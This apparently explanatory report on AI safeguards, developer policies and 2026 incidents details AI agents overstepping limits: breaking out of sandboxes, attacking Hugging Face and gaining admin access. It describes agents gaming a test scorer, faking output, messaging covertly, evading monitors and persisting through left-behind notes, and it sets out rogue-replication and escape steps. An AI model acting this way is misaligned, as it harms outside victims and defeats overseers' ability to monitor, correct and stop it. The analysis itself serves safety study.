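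Public budgets have hardly had time to change much. American agencies usually send their spending requests to the White House in September, the president sends a budget to Congress in February, and the money becomes available in October. An incident in July 2026 could therefore influence the requests for the budget year that starts in October 2027. Money would take fifteen months to arrive through the normal process, although Congress can pass emergency funding sooner. In the earlier worked example, the whole defence took 18 months to build.

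Pandemic funding shows little sign of changing either. In May, as the Ebola emergency began, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned that pandemic risk was growing faster than investment, according to WHO's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). The board asked governments for secure preparedness funding and for "Day Zero" money available as soon as an outbreak starts.

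### What could shorten the delay?

Most of the usual remedies would shorten the time it takes to build a defence. Few of them would give people more warning.

| Remedy | Cause of delay it acts on | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to others | Companies bear little of the loss | Shorter build time, because companies start sooner |
| Insurance with lower premiums for good security | Managers can't see what prevention is worth | Shorter build time |
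| Advance purchase | There are few customers before a crisis | Shorter build time, because production starts before approval |
| Mandatory security standards | Owners wait for an attack or for others to act | Shorter build time once the rule is in force |
| Mandatory reporting, with compensation or legal protection | People who report a danger suffer for it | Longer warning time |

Liability works well only for damage the company could pay for. If the power company in the example had to pay for all $100 billion of damage, it would in theory spend the full $306 million. But if it owned only $5 billion, bankruptcy would cap its loss at that amount, and it would do best to spend about $61 million. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, including extinction, after which nobody could sue.

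Insurers could help by charging companies more for poor security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that premiums based on a company's level of protection would encourage better practice. But insurers have to be able to check that protection, or customers may take less care because somebody else will pay. Insurers also avoid losses that could bankrupt them. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. A policy that excludes the worst attacks gives a company no reason to prepare for them.

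Advance purchase suits vaccines and equipment that nobody buys until an emergency. The G20 panel wants development banks to lend poorer countries the money to order promising vaccines before regulators approve them, with donors sharing the loss if a vaccine fails. It also recommends one or two exercises a year in each region, with factories making real, saleable products so that they find production problems before an outbreak.

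Mandates can make a company protect people it would otherwise ignore, even from losses far larger than the company is worth. In the example, a regulator could require security that cuts the chance of a successful attack to 0.32%. Regulators would have to know which measures would achieve that, and if the rule took as long as the AI Act, work on it would need to begin more than three years before the attack became possible.

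## Do AI developers wait until their safeguards are ready?

An AI company can decide in advance, without waiting for legislation, which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, and then test each model for them. Several leading developers have published such policies, which are the most explicit attempt so far to estimate a threat from AI and build the defence before anyone gets hurt.

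In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) explains how the policies work. Painter is policy director at METR, which drew up an early version of the idea in 2023. A developer names an ability it isn't yet prepared to handle safely, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches that *capability threshold*, the developer adds the safeguards it has promised, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and protecting it from theft. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops making its models more capable until they are.

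Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous can accept such a policy, because a threshold that no model reaches requires little of the company beyond testing. Painter has also seen companies hire more security and safety staff after realising that missing safeguards could delay their next model. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a policy, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though most such measures are still voluntary.

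### How a threshold can fail

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to find relevant tasks that the model fails. This gets harder as models improve. METR spent months designing AI research tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Once a model passes every task, the test shows only that its limit is higher. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

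The developer must then judge whether the result meets the threshold. OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition gives no number for "many", and the company that wants to sell the model decides whether it has reached the threshold.

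Some companies may also have too few staff to put the safeguards in place. Painter says some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the strictest security requirements might mean halting research and moving the entire team to security work.

A policy that mainly governs public release also comes too late for a rogue AI, which could escape while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run and internal use in which models had access to tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the company's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dated from 2023.

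### Twenty-seven days with Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as having High hacking ability, one level below Critical, for the first time. Six months later, an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, did so well in OpenAI's tests that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability. OpenAI announced this on 7 August and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools.

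OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI began a restricted rollout two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

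How much warning OpenAI had depends on when you start counting. It had published its framework 32 months before August 2026, and it got another six months' notice from the first High model. But Astra already had the ability by the time tests revealed it, so for work inside the company the warning time was zero at best, and Astra had been running without some of the new controls.

Public release is different because the developer chooses the date. OpenAI gave itself 27 days to strengthen its safeguards by delaying Astra's public release. It got a good deal done in that time, which suggests that many of the controls were missing because nobody had started on them early enough, rather than because they were especially hard to build.

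It is less clear whether the safeguards were adequate. In a test of ways to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on software that looks for signs of misuse across conversations and blocks suspicious activity.

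OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. But within a month, the company had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

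Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The company paused some training in August, while it was still unsure of Astra's level. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, since it had introduced stricter requirements by then. But OpenAI itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards were good enough and when training could continue.

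### What developers have held back

In each of the main 2026 cases listed below, the company continued much of its other work. During the August pause, for example, OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that research, smaller training runs and products were continuing.

| When | Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, for two weeks | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tests suggested that Astra might be Critical |
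| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and its riskier training environments | Its models broke into outside organisations during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| From late September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly in internal safety tests |
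| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next leading model | No particular incident, according to Anthropic |

Tests led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it, which is how thresholds are supposed to work. In mid-November, the company still cited it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as a model it had held back. Inside the companies, though, developers mostly tightened their controls after an agent had got out. OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it wasn't using them where the attack arose.

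A developer can also be wrong about when it is ready to resume training. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after adding the new requirements. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October.

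In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its public products, but they hadn't verified the repairs by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

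OpenAI now bars its most advanced models from the live internet during training and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes also requiring a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and admits that making them equally rigorous for AI will be difficult. Painter had warned 19 months earlier that developers would soon be unable to argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous, and would instead have to show that their safeguards worked.

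### Policies with a way out

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published plans for safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

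OpenAI had given itself a similar option in April 2025. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, they gain little from a second one, and a careful developer that stops may leave the lead to a careless one. METR's original proposal also allowed a developer to carry on in this situation, provided it told the authorities that the danger was now intolerable, called for government intervention and was open about it with its staff and the public.

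The argument is weaker for rogue AI. If one company has already lost control of a system, a second company losing control still adds risk, because each additional system might escape and succeed. Clauses like these can also lower standards everywhere, because each company can point to whichever rival has the weakest safeguards.

Anthropic's behaviour since February has been more cautious than its policy requires. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next leading model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees to safety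 and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic paused without first having an incident even though it had weakened its promise to pause, while OpenAI, whose framework still contained such a promise, paused after an incident. The wording of a policy therefore seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do. Anthropic could also easily end its voluntary delay, and nobody outside the company can require it to continue past January.

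### The argument for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September that better safety work isn't enough unless companies across the industry also improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, are the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building its successors. After the attack, several leading safety experts had already signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development.

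METR recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If a dangerous ability would have been 12 months away at the old pace, it would arrive in six months at double that pace. If the safeguard takes 12 months to build, that leaves six months without it. A six-week delay would cover about a quarter of that gap. A six-month delay would cover all of it, but Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited that long alone would probably lose its place, so his argument depends on the others slowing down too.

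If AI sped up safety work as much as everything else, the safeguard would also take 6 months and there would be no window. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that safety work will keep pace. A developer can usually tell whether a model has got better at programming, but it is much harder to tell whether it has become safer or has learned to hide its misbehaviour. Work that is hard to measure is probably harder to automate. The institutions that have to respond to AI don't speed up automatically either.

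Chan and colleagues also describe ways in which automation could help. AI systems that do research leave detailed records of their work, people can monitor them continuously, and the human researchers they relieve could spend more time checking results. Nobody yet has good data on which effects are larger. They want companies to measure, among other things, whether AI is speeding up their safety teams as much as the teams that make models more capable.

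In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He considers stopping AI development altogether neither possible nor desirable, but he proposes that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

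The length of the wait would matter most if AI did nearly all the work of building new models. If each model could build the next in 30 days, there would be about 12 new models in a year. A 14-day wait between models would cut that to about 8. A 90-day wait would cut it to about 3, and people would have those 90 days to study each model before it started building the next.

OpenAI made a different proposal within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which the industry could raise as safety techniques improved. They argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand. They would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

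This measure would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI has published its scores, but outsiders can't check them.

### Objections to a slowdown

The most obvious problem is that some competitors won't join in. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Safeguards also cost money even when training continues. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it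 checks, and a less careful rival could use that computing power for its models instead.

Another objection is that the leading companies would benefit from the rules they propose. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that established firms can afford the lawyers needed to comply and would end up writing the rules for everyone else. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Others suspect that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which raised $81 billion in November. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do it much harm. Any such motive is a good reason for outsiders to verify what the company does, though it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

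Someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary could also point to Astra. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in under four weeks, and says it already had the tools to prevent the Hugging Face attack. They could argue that developers should use the defences they have, and that a general slowdown would only keep better AI from the people who defend hospitals and banks. The September escape is evidence against this, because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research systems. But the 11-day pause that followed was enough to find and repair several flaws, which suggests that short, targeted pauses can help without an industry-wide limit.

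### What the law requires

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when giving four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. These evaluators can publish their findings but cannot stop a release.

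The European Commission has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly lists loss of control as a risk category and sets out procedures for reporting incidents to outsiders. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a model that escapes during training in the United States.

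California's law regulates more of what happens inside the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and summarise for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its share sale. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Amodei wants authorities to have the power to block both training and release. When the US government restricted Mythos in June, it showed that it can act against a particular model without such a law.

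In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents involving AI agents. A court could punish the company and order changes, but only after those incidents had happened. California's law also holds each developer mainly to its own safety framework. A company that decides a threshold is too strict can lawfully relax it if it publishes the revised framework and explains the change.

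## How quickly were rogue agents found and stopped, and could one that escaped be shut down?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, two days after the break-in began, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI took another week to connect the attack with its own tests.

This is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI published a detailed account and let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. The records are good enough to time each part of the response.

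### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that they wouldn't hide what the models could do. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents discovered they could use it to leave each other messages.

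Agents in other OpenAI projects had discovered the same thing in May. Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 13–26 May | Exchanged messages through the package service during training, and in some cases reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
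| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during ExploitGym tests | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the service by using it so heavily | OpenAI found the takeover, took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet through another flaw | OpenAI didn't notice |
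| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Still had access to parts of OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Attacked more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alarm led OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21–29 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the models down | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and stopped the last known version on 29 July |

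OpenAI repaired the crashed service quickly and restarted hacking tests just two days after the alarm on 5 July. But the people in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, so they fixed the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. Agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI noticed the threat but badly underestimated its size before building a countermeasure.

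*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of these agents had an impossible task. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

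Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce answers that the test's automatic scorer would accept. They then wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. Much of the later activity was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up, and the agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows they knew this was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because they expected the research to help the group.

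The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running their first commands on a Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers. OpenAI began containing its agents within about a day of the alarm on 19 July. Even if that alarm had gone off when the break-in started, an equally fast response could have come after the agents had gained that access.

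The attack also took place on a weekend. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained passwords and some internal data. A victim can contain an attack before anyone has identified the attacker. Hugging Face did so, and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

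Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The attack had already weakened when Hugging Face cut off access the next day, so we can't tell how well the company would have coped with all 700 agents still working.

OpenAI found the connection to the attack on Hugging Face partly by chance. The alarm on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

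Cleaning up took longer. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 collections of files that they had used for messages. Ending the first group's work hadn't removed the danger, because on 19 July agents running a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI believed it had shut down all the models involved by 23 July, but it later found another version, which it stopped on 29 July. The shutdown took nine days after OpenAI knew what to look for, even on computers it controlled.

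### How long did other incidents go unnoticed?

The published record of the other 2026 incidents is much thinner, and many of the dates are missing.

| Incident | Action | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | August | Unknown | September, to the Australian government |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems during tests (four cases) | From April | After 72 days in one case, otherwise unknown | Unknown | July to September |
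| Gemini, Google's model, breaches an outside system during a test | Unknown | Unknown, with a delay of about four months | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 19–20 July at OpenAI | 13 July at Hugging Face, 20–29 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Models take 19 unauthorised actions in British government tests | Unknown | By August | Tests paused in August | August |
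| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy outgoing email secretly | Some weeks before 18 November | Unknown | Not needed, as it never ran them | 18 November |

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts 84 days between the action against the Medicare portal and the warning to Australia. A tip from the police revealed the 72-day case at Anthropic. By comparison, the median human intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days. Parnes co-founded a security company and has reason to pick striking examples, so these delays may not be typical. But the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which could have the longest delays.

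Hindustan Times describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because somebody had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its attack, failed, and went on to read a stranger's personal information. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real computers installed. Some of these models probably mistook real systems for part of the exercise. That makes the cases less worrying as evidence of AI's goals, but the harm to people outside the test was still real.

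The November incident went much better. After losing the earlier part of its working memory, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have sent copies of someone's outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions from attackers. The sceptics expect harmless early warnings like this one.

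In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The August figure includes the weeks after the Hugging Face attack became news, when people were probably more likely to report incidents, so the true rate may not have risen.

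In July, Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI, the agents' developer, did. Hugging Face could see strange activity but not where it came from, while OpenAI had records of everything its agents had done but wasn't looking for such activity. OpenAI might have identified the source on 17 July if it had searched those records for Hugging Face's name when it asked about its own data. Whenever a company reports an attack by an unknown AI, developers could search their records for that company's name, which would take very little effort.

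### What each side can take from the incidents

The sceptics can point out that nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems in two days, and OpenAI later shut down the models behind it. OpenAI also paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards. Three months after Hugging Face's announcement, the American government published advice on handling such incidents. Society noticed a new kind of harm while it was still small and began to respond, much as the sceptics had predicted.

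Those who are more concerned can answer that OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop its agents, in May, in June and at the start of July. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get. Learning from such a warning is also slow. The outside investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, although OpenAI limited it to seven questions. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation, which would include finding out which parts of the training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. OpenAI released a more capable model eight days after the report came out.

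Neither side can treat the incidents as a trial run of a catastrophe, because these agents weren't trying to cause one. They wanted to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The agents also left tens of thousands of messages about their plans where OpenAI could read them, and wrote down their reasons for joining in. An AI that wanted to hurt people would presumably be more careful, so it could take much longer to detect than the times in the table suggest.

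Some agents tried to hide what they were doing, though the investigators saw them do so only to deceive the automatic scorer. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked output, always in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the records its monitors rely on. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since the investigators were working from records that OpenAI had given them. The problem may also be growing. In OpenAI's tests, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model the company released in November was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

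The conditions were also unusual, because the tests combined impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI later repeated some tests with the instructions and software that its customers use, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This supports OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But developers need to test models without safeguards to find out what the models can do, so the riskiest work will often have the weakest protection.

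The agents met the first half of the definition of rogue AI, since they certainly pursued ends that OpenAI hadn't authorised. The second half, that the developer can't reliably direct or stop the system, is harder to apply. OpenAI didn't know about the agents' activity for eleven days after they reached the internet, but it could stop them once it knew. I'd call this a temporary loss of control, which ended because the models were still running on OpenAI's computers.

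### What if the AI ran somewhere else?

A developer can shut down an agent running on its own computers, though it may not think to. Even if the agent has broken into a dozen other companies, once the developer stops the model, only programs the agent left running can still use the stolen access. To avoid being shut down this way, an AI would have to copy its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers that somebody else controls and keep running there. Anyone can legally copy the weights of an open-weight model.

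*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by METR, describes what might happen next. The escaped copies would earn money, for instance through online fraud, and spend it on more computing power. They would spread across many hidden locations, making it hard for the authorities to shut most of them down. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to this, but disagreed about how large the population of copies could become. No model at the time could have carried out the whole plan, so the paper is best read as an account of what a rogue AI would need to do.

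The number of rogue copies is hard to predict because a moderate difference in policing can decide whether the population grows rapidly or dies out. Suppose 1,000 copies earn enough to double their number every month, and the authorities then find and shut down 30% of them each month. After six months, there are about 7,500 copies. If the authorities shut down 50% each month, the number stays at 1,000, and if they shut down 70%, only about 47 are left after six months.

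Finding nearly all the copies once isn't enough. If one operation removed 99% of 1,000 copies, the remaining ten could grow back to 1,000 in less than seven months. At this rate, a population that went unnoticed for 84 days, as the action against the Medicare portal did, would be about seven times larger by the time anyone started looking.

The copies might not double every month. Running a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware, and each copy has to earn more than it costs. It would compete with legal AI systems that don't have to hide, and as those systems got cheaper, it would have to charge less for honest work. Fraud might pay better but would attract the attention of banks and the police. A rogue population could therefore stay small for a long time, which would limit the damage it could do but might also make it harder to find.

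In 2023, the best models succeeded at about 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether a model could replicate itself. By 2025, two models succeeded at more than 60%, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests cover separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, copying the model and keeping the copy running. If an escape needed five independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because a model might be able to retry failed steps, and Mythos 5 and Astra are considerably stronger than those two models.

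A model can also start gathering resources without anyone suggesting it. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working on ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside computers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that the agents in use in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR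 expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from METR's assessment without the public finding out, and each could remove private information about itself from the report. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its assessment. These conditions tend to make the companies look better, so I give more weight to METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible than to its reassurance about robust ones. The report also does not conclude that models can evade shutdown outside the laboratory, which the forecasters in 2023 had agreed would be the most informative finding.

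The July attack fits METR's assessment fairly well. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days without permission, but their project faded when their runs ended. One role did outlast an individual run, because the agent that started the main message board passed it to a later agent with the same task, which then gave hundreds of assignments to others. None of this required copying a model's weights. As long as a company keeps launching new agents, a project can survive in the notes that old ones leave behind, so the company has to find the notes as well as stop the agents to end it.

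### Stopping agents inside a company

The American government's advice deals mainly with agents that are still running on their developer's systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST (the national standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document calls these agents "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", so it isn't a claim about how capable the agents are.

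Companies should expect agents to find misconfigurations and flaws often, and should decide in advance how to score the severity of an incident or near miss. With such a scale, the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June would not have had to rely only on their own judgement. The advice also includes watching in particular for agents that copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it, either of which could be the start of an escape.

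When a company detects an incident, it should automatically end the affected runs and pause similar agents, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. I think this is the most useful of the practices, because the response doesn't have to wait for a human decision. Ending a test run by mistake also does little harm. If a monitor wrongly stopped ten runs a day, engineers would lose some computing time and restart them. Ten mistakes a day would be much harder to accept from a system that could disconnect a hospital, so automatic shutdown is easier to justify in AI research than in most of the places a rogue AI might attack.

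The company should then check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. If OpenAI had done this before restarting its tests on 7 July, it might still have missed the attack, because the next day's agents used a different flaw. A monitor that detected messages between agents would have had a better chance of catching it than one that detected use of the old route to the internet.

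Parnes objects that the advice leaves victims exposed. The advice does tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but following it is optional, and a developer can't notify victims until it knows what its agent has done. In early December CISA also urged potential victims, namely government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, to contain intrusions by AI agents faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Some American banks are already restricting what their own agents can reach and reviewing how to stop them.

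### Stopping an AI on somebody else's computers

If an AI has escaped, the companies that rent out computing power could do the most to stop it. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines within minutes, without having to understand the AI running on them. But it has to know which machines the AI is using. A rogue AI would probably use stolen accounts or human helpers, and to the provider, its activity might look much like that of any other customer running an AI model.

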